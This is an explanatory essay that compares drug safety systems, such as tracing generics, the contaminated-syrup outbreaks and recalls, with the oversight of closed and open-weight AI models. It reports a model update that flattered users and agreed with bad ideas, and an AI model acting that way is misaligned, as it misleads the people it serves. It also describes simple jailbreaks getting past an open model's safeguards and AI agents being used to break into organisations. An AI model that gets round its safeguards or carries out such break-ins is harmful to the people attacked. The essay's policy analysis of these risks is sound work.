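It is also often unclear from a report who made the medicine. *Patterns in spontaneous adverse event reporting among branded and generic antiepileptic drugs* (Bohn, Kortepeter and colleagues, 2015) studied US reports on five epilepsy drugs. Originators sent most of the reports, and generic producers sent few, even when generics made up more than 90% of prescriptions. When the researchers read 2,500 reports by hand, they could not tell in 84% of cases whether the patient had taken the brand or a generic, let alone which company's generic. If that held in the invented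 example, only one or two of the nine reports about the bad company's product would identify it, fewer than the five needed for a signal.

This is another reason for caution about Ball's finding that generics from India had more reports of serious harm than American ones. A comparison between producers can use only the reports that can be linked to a producer, and these may not be typical.

Health workers in Uganda said that patients who reported reactions to the HIV drug dolutegravir often could not name the brand or batch, according to *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions*. Some patients came back so late that they could not remember when the reaction had started. Donors often buy the country's HIV drugs from a single source and deliver them to clinics nationwide, so clinicians may not know the brand or batch either. The Medicines Patent Pool's licensees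 have to report harm, but a producer can only report what it hears about. Matching the donors' purchase records with the clinics' reports could supply some of the missing information.

The law does not always require the missing information. For biological medicines, which are made by living cells, the European Union requires reports to include the brand name and batch number. *Synthetic polypeptides using a biologic as a reference medicinal product* points out that this rule does not cover synthetic generic copies of these medicines. It gives the example of a synthetic version of teriparatide that one company sells under 11 brand names in different member states. Even where the rule applies, many reports are incomplete. *Biosimilars in Oncology* cites Dutch data in which 76% of reports on biological medicines had a traceable brand name but only 5% had a batch number.

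Having more producers therefore made harm harder to trace, mostly because nobody recorded whose product the patient had taken. None of these studies shows that a regulator missed a dangerous generic for this reason. The originators' warning about tracing harm was fair, although better record-keeping would largely solve the problem.

### How doctors found the contaminated syrups

On 21 June 2022 a shipment of children's syrups from the Indian company Maiden arrived in The Gambia. Over the next five weeks a kidney specialist at the country's only teaching hospital saw an unusual number of young children with kidney failure, according to Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues (2025), in *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children*. The specialist alerted the health ministry on 26 July.

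The ministry could not check how unusual this was because The Gambia did not routinely collect figures on kidney injury. *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023) describes what followed. By 12 August the ministry knew of 37 cases and 30 deaths. On 7 September it told the public to stop using paracetamol syrups, and on 16 September it did the same for promethazine syrups, because doctors had noticed that the sick children had taken them. Laboratory tests of 23 samples then found the solvents in four Maiden products. The WHO issued a worldwide alert on 5 October, 71 days after the specialist's warning.

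Investigators later compared 63 of the sick children with 258 children from the same villages. About 59% of the sick children had taken one of the suspect syrups, against 6% of the others.

The reporting system for drug reactions does not appear to have contributed to the discovery. At the median rate of under-reporting, the 82 cases would have produced about five reports, and the doctors did not at first know a medicine was to blame. Statistical detection suits reactions whose cases accumulate slowly among many patients in many countries, but these children died within weeks in a country of fewer than three million people.

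The same thing happened in India in 2025. A paediatrician in Madhya Pradesh noticed a surge of sick children in late August, according to ThePrint. Doctors at a government hospital in Nagpur, in the neighbouring state, then realised that many of their kidney patients came from one small area, and on 16 September they alerted the hospital in that district. A Nagpur unit that watches for disease outbreaks also flagged the cluster, according to The Hitavada's *Cough syrup toxicity crisis*. The surveillance that helped was tracking illness rather than medicines.

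Routine testing can do better than either. In November 2023 the drug authority of the Maldives, a much smaller country than Pakistan, found contamination in a Pakistani allergy syrup called Alergo during a routine check, and Australia's regulator confirmed it (The Jakarta Post, *WHO says more contaminated medicinal syrups found in new regions*, 2023). Nobody had reported any injuries. Pakistan's regulator then inspected the manufacturer, Pharmix, found contamination in several of its other products, and ordered it to stop making liquid medicines.

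### Getting a bad batch back

A recall depends on the batch number, which appears on the pack and identifies everything the factory made in one run. The factory records which wholesalers received each batch, and the wholesalers record which pharmacies they supplied. When a regulator orders a recall, the company contacts its customers, they contact theirs, and everyone returns or destroys the stock. Comparing the amount returned with the amount made shows how much is still missing. If the product is dangerous, the recall has to reach patients' homes too.

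The WHO cannot order a recall. When a national regulator reports a bad product, the WHO can check the facts with the manufacturer and publish an alert listing the batch numbers, but each country has to search for the product itself.

In The Gambia, withdrawing the medicines meant going from house to house. The ministry worked with the Red Cross, UNICEF and others to collect all of Maiden's products and every paracetamol, promethazine and cough syrup, whoever made it. Radio stations and places of worship spread the warning. Many families could not have sorted the bottles themselves, since only 14 of the 26 caregivers whom investigators interviewed could name the manufacturer of any medicine they had given their child.

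The Pharmix syrups show that a contaminated batch can reach several countries before anyone looks for it. One batch of Alergo from February 2022 turned up in Belize, Fiji, Laos, the Maldives and Pakistan, according to a notice from the Philippine FDA. When it was discovered, it was 21 months old and three months from expiry, so people had probably taken much of it already. Pakistan issued a recall notice in November. In December, WHO's *Medical Product Alert No. 8/2023* (2023) covered 23 batches of five products found in four WHO regions, and warned that the syrups might have reached other countries through formal or informal markets. It also noted that the WHO had already published six alerts on other contaminated liquid medicines, so new products kept appearing despite the warnings.

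Distributor records can also be wrong. In 2023 Australia's regulator identified a contaminated cough syrup from the Indian company QP Pharmachem, as Dawn reported. The syrup was in the Marshall Islands and Micronesia, but the company's managing director said he had exported the batch of 18,346 bottles to Cambodia, according to Patient Safety Learning's *WHO issues alert over another India-made cough syrup*. Either someone moved it across the Pacific without telling him, or he was mistaken about where it went.

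Sometimes regulators cannot trace a harmful medicine to its manufacturer. The syrup Naturcold contained up to 28.6% diethylene glycol, nearly 300 times the limit. Its label named a company in England, but British regulators confirmed that the company did not exist (Malta Medicines Authority's *Substandard (contaminated) Syrup Medicines*). Inspectors could still take bottles off the shelves, but they had no records of where the others were.

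Recall works only partly, then, and works worst where records are poor. It still has a major advantage, because even a batch that nobody recovers will be used up or expire within a few years.

### What the provider of a closed model can do

A company that keeps its AI model on its own servers is better able than any drug maker to find harm after release and withdraw the product. Every request passes through its computers, so it can look for patterns of misuse, ban an account, tighten a filter, or change the model for everyone on the same day.

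In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model update, much like a drugmaker recalling a drug. It had updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April, and no user had to return or delete anything.

But OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and users raised the alarm, as doctors did with the syrups. A provider sees what its customers type but seldom learns what happened next. A patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice and ends up in hospital may never mention it to the chatbot. A banned customer can open another account or move to another company's model. The provider also decides what to tell outsiders, except where a law requires it to report.

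Governments seeking sovereign AI object to the power to withdraw a model. Any mechanism that can recall a faulty model from a foreign ministry within hours can also enforce an embargo on that ministry, as the June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models showed.

A developer that publishes its weights gives up this control. It receives no record of what people ask the downloaded copies, doesn't know who has them, and cannot change them. If it discovers a fault, it can release a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it, and the old file doesn't expire as medicine does.

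A company that hosts an open-weight model can see users' requests and replace the model, as a closed provider can, but the licences and laws described so far do not require it to tell the developer about harm.

### Who must report an AI incident

A few AI laws now require reports of serious harm. In all of them the duty falls mainly on the developer.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives developers between two and 15 days to report, depending on the harm, from when they learn that their model was involved. A second reporting duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the EU has moved to postpone the rules on those.

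California's law on advanced models requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The term covers injuries that result from tampering with a model's weights or losing control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's law, which is not yet in force, will set a 72-hour deadline for reporting.

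Volunteers and international bodies also keep public lists of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, accepts submissions from anyone and links them to news reports. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers incidents from the news.

The table compares how each scheme would treat a hard case in which someone alters an open-weight model, harms a stranger with it, and leaves no trace of who was running it.

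| Scheme | Who reports | Deadline | The hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer | Up to 15 days under the code | Only if the original developer hears of it and the duty extends to altered copies |
| California | The developer, though members of the public can also report | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Only if the harm is very severe, and probably only through a public report |
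| Public databases | Anyone | None | Covered, but nobody has to report or respond |

Therefore, no law clearly requires anyone to report the hard case. The person who altered the model usually has no duty to do so either. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

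The gap is narrower when the operator is known. If a hospital builds an altered model into a medical device, for example, the rules on reporting faulty devices can apply. A ministry could also write a reporting duty into its contracts with hosts.

The databases can record an event even if nobody knows which model was involved. They are therefore useful as a list of things that have gone wrong, but entries that don't identify the model can't support the kind of analysis that drug regulators do. Calculating a reporting ratio for AI would require reports that name the model and its version, as a drug report should name the producer and batch, but an altered model has no version number that outsiders would recognise. The entries also depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover, so harm in poorer countries is probably under-represented, as it is in VigiBase.

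### Tracing and withdrawing published weights

People have suggested three partial substitutes for batch numbers, distributor records and recall.

Researchers have trained models to give a particular odd answer to a secret question, and some of these fingerprints survive later fine-tuning. An investigator who suspects that a service runs on a certain model can ask it the question and check the answer. A hash of the model file would not work for this, because any fine-tuning changes it.

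But to check a fingerprint, the investigator must be able to question the model, which rules out a copy on a private server. A victim who has only a fraudulent email or a piece of malicious code cannot question the model that wrote it. The test question must also stay secret, since anyone who knows it can train the model to stop giving the identifying answer. Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the original developer, not whoever was running the copy.

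**Registers** would record who has the weights. Sites such as Hugging Face already let developers require a name and contact details before a download, and could keep such records for all models above some level of risk. These registers would be the closest equivalent to a wholesaler's records, and would be most useful for warning honest users. A hospital that had downloaded a model could receive a notice that researchers had found a fault and that a corrected version was available.

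A register of people who download models would catch few of those planning harm, because they can give a false name or get a copy from a friend. It would also list the dissidents who, according to Gladstein, download models so that no company can hand their names to a government.

Removal would stop the main sites from distributing a model. CEPS wants to put legal duties on these sites and calls such regulation the one option Europe hasn't yet used.

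The history of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator released in 2022, suggests that withdrawing an open-weight model may not take it out of circulation. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION-5B, the public collection of image links used to build the model's training data, included links to images of child sexual abuse. They recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked added safety measures. Runway, which had published the model, deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024. Other users soon uploaded the same files there again.

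Here, the site could have blocked the new copies but did not, so firmer duties might have made a difference. Removal would probably also work better for very large models. Few people will store and share the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 without a reason, whereas a seven-gigabyte model fits on a cheap memory stick. Small models are also the ones that anybody can run without a host.

None of these measures recovers copies that people already have. Removing a model is like ordering a company to stop selling a medicine without recalling what it has sold. Removal can still reduce harm, since most people who would use a faulty model carelessly will not look for a banned one.

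### What outsiders can find in open weights

Supporters of open weights can reply that openness helps people find faults, which they must do before anyone can correct them. The Stanford researchers could examine LAION-5B because it was public. Outsiders cannot examine the training data of most closed image generators, so similar problems there might go unnoticed, or the company might notice and say nothing.

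The example supports open data more than open weights, because most developers who publish weights keep their training data secret. But outsiders can still learn a lot from the weights. They can run the same version for years and repeat each other's tests, while the provider of a closed model may change or retire it during a study. They can examine the model's internals as well as its answers. They can remove its safeguards to see what it could do without them, which a closed provider's terms usually forbid. CAISI tested how easily attackers could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models without needing DeepSeek's permission.

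The drug record partly supports this argument. The university researchers who found the bad cancer drugs in four African countries obtained samples and tested them. Ranbaxy's false data were in confidential files and came to light because a former manager reported them. Closed AI companies are more like the second case, so outsiders may depend on employees who speak up. California's law helps somewhat by protecting those who report catastrophic risks.

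A closed provider can correct a fault very quickly but may miss it or keep quiet about it. With open weights, outsiders are more likely to find and publish a fault, but the developer cannot correct copies that others have already downloaded. Openness may be better for a ministry that runs its own model and follows the research, because it can install the corrected version itself. This does little to protect people from somebody else's copy, whose owner may prefer the faulty version.

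Studying the weights also does not reveal what people are doing with them. It resembles the Maldives' laboratory test more than the Gambian doctor's warning, and AI has few equivalents of that doctor. Bastani and colleagues recommended that The Gambia strengthen "event-based surveillance", which looks for unusual clusters of harm in rumours and informal reports before anyone knows the cause. This is an inference from the syrup cases, but hospitals, banks and the teams that respond to computer attacks could do the same for AI. They would report a sudden rise in a certain kind of injury, fraud or intrusion whether or not they could tell which model was behind it, just as the specialist in Banjul did not know which syrup was responsible.

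## Harm to people who never used the product

The parents who gave their children the contaminated syrups wanted the medicine to work. When a medicine fails, the patient or doctor has good reason to complain and warn others. Someone who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers also wants the product to work, but if it does, he has nothing to complain about and would ignore a request to replace it with a safer version. The harm falls on the hospital and its patients, who never chose the model and may never learn which one he used.

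Drug regulators mostly look for defects, meaning that a product falls short of its specification or does something its maker did not intend, but people can misuse a product that has no defect. Better quality control makes a tablet safer for everyone who takes it, whereas a model that writes better code is also better at writing malicious code. Even if AI had its own versions of bioequivalence tests, factory inspections and prequalification, and they all worked well, they might not prevent a single deliberate attack. This is probably the most serious objection to the drug comparison, though it is an inference from the two records.

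Testing models and collecting complaints can help with some of the harm that AI does to strangers, much as they do with faulty medicines. For example, a benefits office might use a fine-tuned model that has become less accurate and wrongly rejects claims. The claimants never chose the model, but they know that the office turned them down, so they can complain. The office doesn't want to make mistakes, so it has a reason to test the model and look into complaints.

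Medicines can harm strangers too. Weak drugs may breed resistant infections, and people divert strong painkillers to others who misuse them.

### Weak tablets and resistant infections

Some microbes in a patient may have a mutation that lets them survive a modest dose of a drug. A larger dose kills more microbes and leaves fewer that could mutate, but it also gives any surviving mutant a bigger advantage over other microbes. Resistance therefore emerges fastest at an intermediate dose, according to *The uncertain role of substandard and falsified medicines* (Cavany, Nanyonga and colleagues, 2023). The table shows what this means for a drug whose normal dose is high enough to kill partly resistant microbes.

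| Drug in the tablet | Ordinary microbes | Partly resistant microbes | Risk of new resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | Die | Die | Low |
| Somewhat too little | Die | Survive and multiply | High |
| Very little or none | Survive | Survive, with no advantage | Low at first |

A tablet with no drug in it can still contribute to resistance later. While the patient goes untreated, the infection grows and can spread to other people. By the time the patient takes an effective medicine, there are more microbes and a greater chance that one of them is resistant. But if a drug's normal dose is already below the level most likely to produce resistance, a weaker tablet could slow the emergence of resistance, though the patient would do worse.

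The evidence is thin, and nobody has worked out how much substandard and falsified medicines contribute to drug resistance. About 10% of antimicrobials in poorer countries may be substandard or falsified, and antibiotic resistance caused an estimated 1.3 million deaths worldwide in 2019. *Substandard and falsified antibiotics* (Zabala, Bellingham and colleagues, 2022) describes the relationship between the two as poorly understood. In laboratory experiments, degraded rifampicin, a tuberculosis drug, favoured resistance genes in two species of bacteria, neither of which causes tuberculosis. Low levels of dihydroartemisinin, a key malaria drug, favoured resistant malaria parasites. Researchers have linked substandard malaria drugs to a 28.5% treatment failure rate during an epidemic in a refugee camp in Pakistan, which is evidence of harm to patients but not of spreading resistance.

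A country that buys only prequalified malaria drugs can still import resistant parasites from a neighbour that doesn't, just as a ministry that uses a well-tested model can still be attacked by someone using another one. But patients want full-strength tablets, so inspecting factories usually serves both them and their neighbours, whereas an attacker has no such shared interest with his victims.

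The overuse of effective antibiotics, which also breeds resistance, is a closer parallel. The WHO sorts antibiotics into groups called Access, Watch and Reserve, and asks health systems to save the Reserve group for infections that other drugs cannot treat. A doctor may therefore refuse a patient an effective drug to protect people neither of them will meet. But this depends on the doctor's cooperation, and pharmacies in many countries sell antibiotics without a prescription.

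### Controlled drugs and untreated pain

Morphine relieves severe pain, but people also misuse it. Governments control it through the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, which covers opioids and several other drugs. Later treaties added sedatives, stimulants and the chemicals that illegal laboratories need.

Each year a government estimates how much of each narcotic its hospitals and laboratories will need. The International Narcotics Control Board, a treaty body in Vienna, reviews the estimates, which then limit how much the country may make or import. A government that runs short can submit a higher figure. For every international shipment, the importing government issues a certificate, the exporting government checks it before authorising the shipment, and the importing government then confirms how much arrived. If the two countries' figures don't match, the board can ask where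 the missing drugs went.

Poorer countries get very little pain relief under this system. A commission set up by *The Lancet* estimated in 2017 that low-income countries received about 0.1 tonne of the about 299 tonnes of opioid painkillers, measured as morphine, distributed worldwide each year. Most people dying of cancer there had nothing stronger than paracetamol.

The treaty does not require this, and its preamble calls narcotics "indispensable for the relief of pain and suffering". But a health ministry that bases its estimate on last year's use will request almost no morphine if the country used almost none. Many countries also added strict rules, such as letting only a few doctors prescribe morphine, and some doctors feared prosecution. Morphine is long off patent, so companies have little reason to promote it. Under the same treaty, Uganda allowed trained nurses to prescribe liquid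 morphine mixed locally from imported powder, and many more patients could then get it.

The limits also did not prevent an epidemic of opioid misuse in a rich country. Purdue, which developed OxyContin, misled American doctors about the risk of addiction, and US regulators let manufacturers produce more as prescriptions rose.

Designers of vetted access to AI models could learn from both failures, though no one in the AI debate covered here makes the comparison. Officials tend to notice the misuse they failed to prevent more than the patients who went without. The treaty's method would also be hard to copy because it depends on counting a substance that people use up. Someone who shares model weights still has them, and no shipment crosses a border for customs officers to weigh.

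### What attackers are doing with open models

On 24 November 2026, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Attackers were using programs that let an AI model plan and carry out a break-in step by step. Security teams had built these programs to test their own defences. According to Martin (2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), the attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access to closed models from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used Artex, the most prominent of these programs, to break into the European Commission in October.

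CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports similar evidence from CrowdStrike, a security company that tracks dozens of groups handing more decisions to AI agents. CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui said older open models, such as DeepSeek's, work well enough for many attackers because their safeguards are easy to get round. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker identified the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in the organisation's systems.

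So criminals do use open models to harm people who never used them. It is less clear how many of these attacks depended on open weights, because the NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many bought illicit access to closed ones. Its officials said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks they had seen. The attacks had, however, become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

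Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, then the strongest open model for hacking, in August, a month before the rise began. The timing fits the theory that stronger open models caused the rise. But many of the groups Loui described were using older models, so better attack programs may explain as much of the rise as stronger models do.

### What an open model adds

Researchers use the term marginal risk for the harm attackers could do with a released model beyond what they could do without it. It depends on what attackers already have, which may include search engines, ordinary hacking tools, older open models and stolen accounts for closed models.

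Open models can make hacking cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the costs of open and closed models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. At the lower price, an attacker who expects to fail against most targets can afford to try many more of them. These figures use advertised prices, and AISI did not run the open models through their developers' own services, so actual costs may differ.

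Attackers can also use an open model without depending on its provider. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and users can strip the safeguards from any open model. The more important difference is that a closed provider can ban a customer it catches. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a US government review of open weights, cites OpenAI's claim that it could stop state-linked hackers from using ChatGPT only because it controlled access. The same case shows that attackers used closed models even when open ones were available. The review concluded that the marginal risk of open models for military research was unknown.

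Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (October 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use those fixes to identify the flaws and, with about $1,000 of computing in total, build attacks on six recent releases. Anyone using one of those releases could have had their files and saved passwords stolen just by loading a malicious web page. Some hackers could already do this work, but few are skilled enough, and they would have needed far more time.

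The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has argued that such additions amount to less than people feared. In early October he wrote that if the weights of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attacks would have increased and existing trends would have accelerated, but there would have been no catastrophe. He based this on GLM-5.3, which had reached roughly that level, yet little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he mostly stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word in his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought it understated the disruption for people who had expected none, but suited those who, like him, had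 expected some. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, since the Firefox attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

OpenAI judged gpt-oss safe to publish because it was not much more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues objected that this test of marginal risk was a "moving target". If developers accept any release that makes attackers at most 10% more capable than they already are, eight releases could each pass the test and together make attackers 1.1^8 = 2.14 times as capable.

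Drug regulators avoid a similar problem by comparing each new generic with the originator's medicine rather than with the last generic they approved. If each copy could deliver 5% less of the drug than the one before, the fifth would deliver only 77% as much as the original (0.95^5). Evaluators of AI models could likewise keep a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do on a given date. This would show how much risk had built up, but it would not settle whether to publish a particular model, because withholding it protects almost nobody if people can already download an equally dangerous one.

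### How far open models lag

The usefulness of restricting a model therefore depends on how soon someone else will publish its equal. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

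AISI tested models on short hacking tasks and on a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It repeated the exercise on harder simulated networks in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The table adds Raschka's figure for general ability.

| Estimate | Open model | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
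| AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, July, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Under 7 months |
| Barry, October, cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 (August) | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (March and April) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December, harder networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | About 5 months |
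| Raschka, December, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | A closed model from 93 days earlier | 3 months |

The figures are closer than they look, because AISI measures the time between the two models' releases, while Barry counts back from October. GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind by AISI's method when it came out in August. Under Barry's method, the lag grows by a month every month until somebody releases a better open model, and then drops suddenly.

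AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap has since narrowed, though the institute thinks it has roughly held since July. Meanwhile, downloadable models have become much more capable. The simulated networks in the July tests had no active defenders, so a good score doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-defended company.

### What a few months are worth

People who oppose restrictions can say that a developer that keeps its weights private gives up the benefits of openness, while attackers get something equivalent within half a year anyway. A rule that covered only American developers would achieve even less. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders, about three months further behind than Moonshot's. The timing of Chinese releases therefore determines when attackers get a new ability, at least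 for now.

Supporters of restrictions can answer that defenders need those months, which AISI calls preparation time. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before a comparable open model arrived about five months later. This is Anthropic's account of its own programme, and the flaws still had to be fixed once they were found. But software makers seem to have used the time. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in early November that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

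Whether the lag helps an organisation depends on how fast it can act. A four-month lag protects a software company well if it installs fixes within weeks. No lag in the table protects a hospital that takes a year to update its machines, and the hospital would benefit more from money and technicians than from a delay in someone else's release. Mozilla's published fixes show that even a good repair can help attackers until users install it. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because organisations cannot yet rely on AI to defend their systems unsupervised (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

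Delay also harms defenders who were not chosen for early access. After closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in to its systems, the company relied on an open one. A hospital or a small country's security agency that no American company has selected may have no access to a strong model without restrictions, except an open one.

Delay was easier to judge in the disputes over HIV drugs than it is with open-weight AI. Once a generic had passed its checks, each further month without it harmed patients and protected only the original manufacturer's sales. Delaying the release of a model that can be used to attack strangers may protect people, but only if someone spends that time fixing the vulnerable systems.

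### Biological misuse

Results for hacking don't carry over to biology, and AISI warns against using its cyber tests to draw conclusions about other abilities. When *Beyond the Binary* appeared in July 2025, nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but the paper did not treat this as evidence of safety. It cited broad agreement among experts that future models would probably help motivated people with only average expertise, including people trying to create new pathogens.

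Almost all the victims of a biological attack would be people who had never used the model, and an infection could cross borders as resistant microbes do. A few months' lead also helps defenders less against biological attacks than against cyberattacks, because a company can repair its software in days or weeks, whereas Amodei expects a defence against a weaponised virus to take years.

Someone planning such an attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a download doesn't provide. Özcan and colleagues therefore recommend more rigorous screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which companies make to customers' specifications. This part of the problem most resembles the control of morphine, because a supplier can refuse an order and an official can check what a laboratory received. Screening works the same way whether the customer learned from an open model, a closed one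 or a textbook. But it could repeat the treaty's mistake if suppliers find it easier to refuse unfamiliar laboratories in poorer countries than to check who they are.
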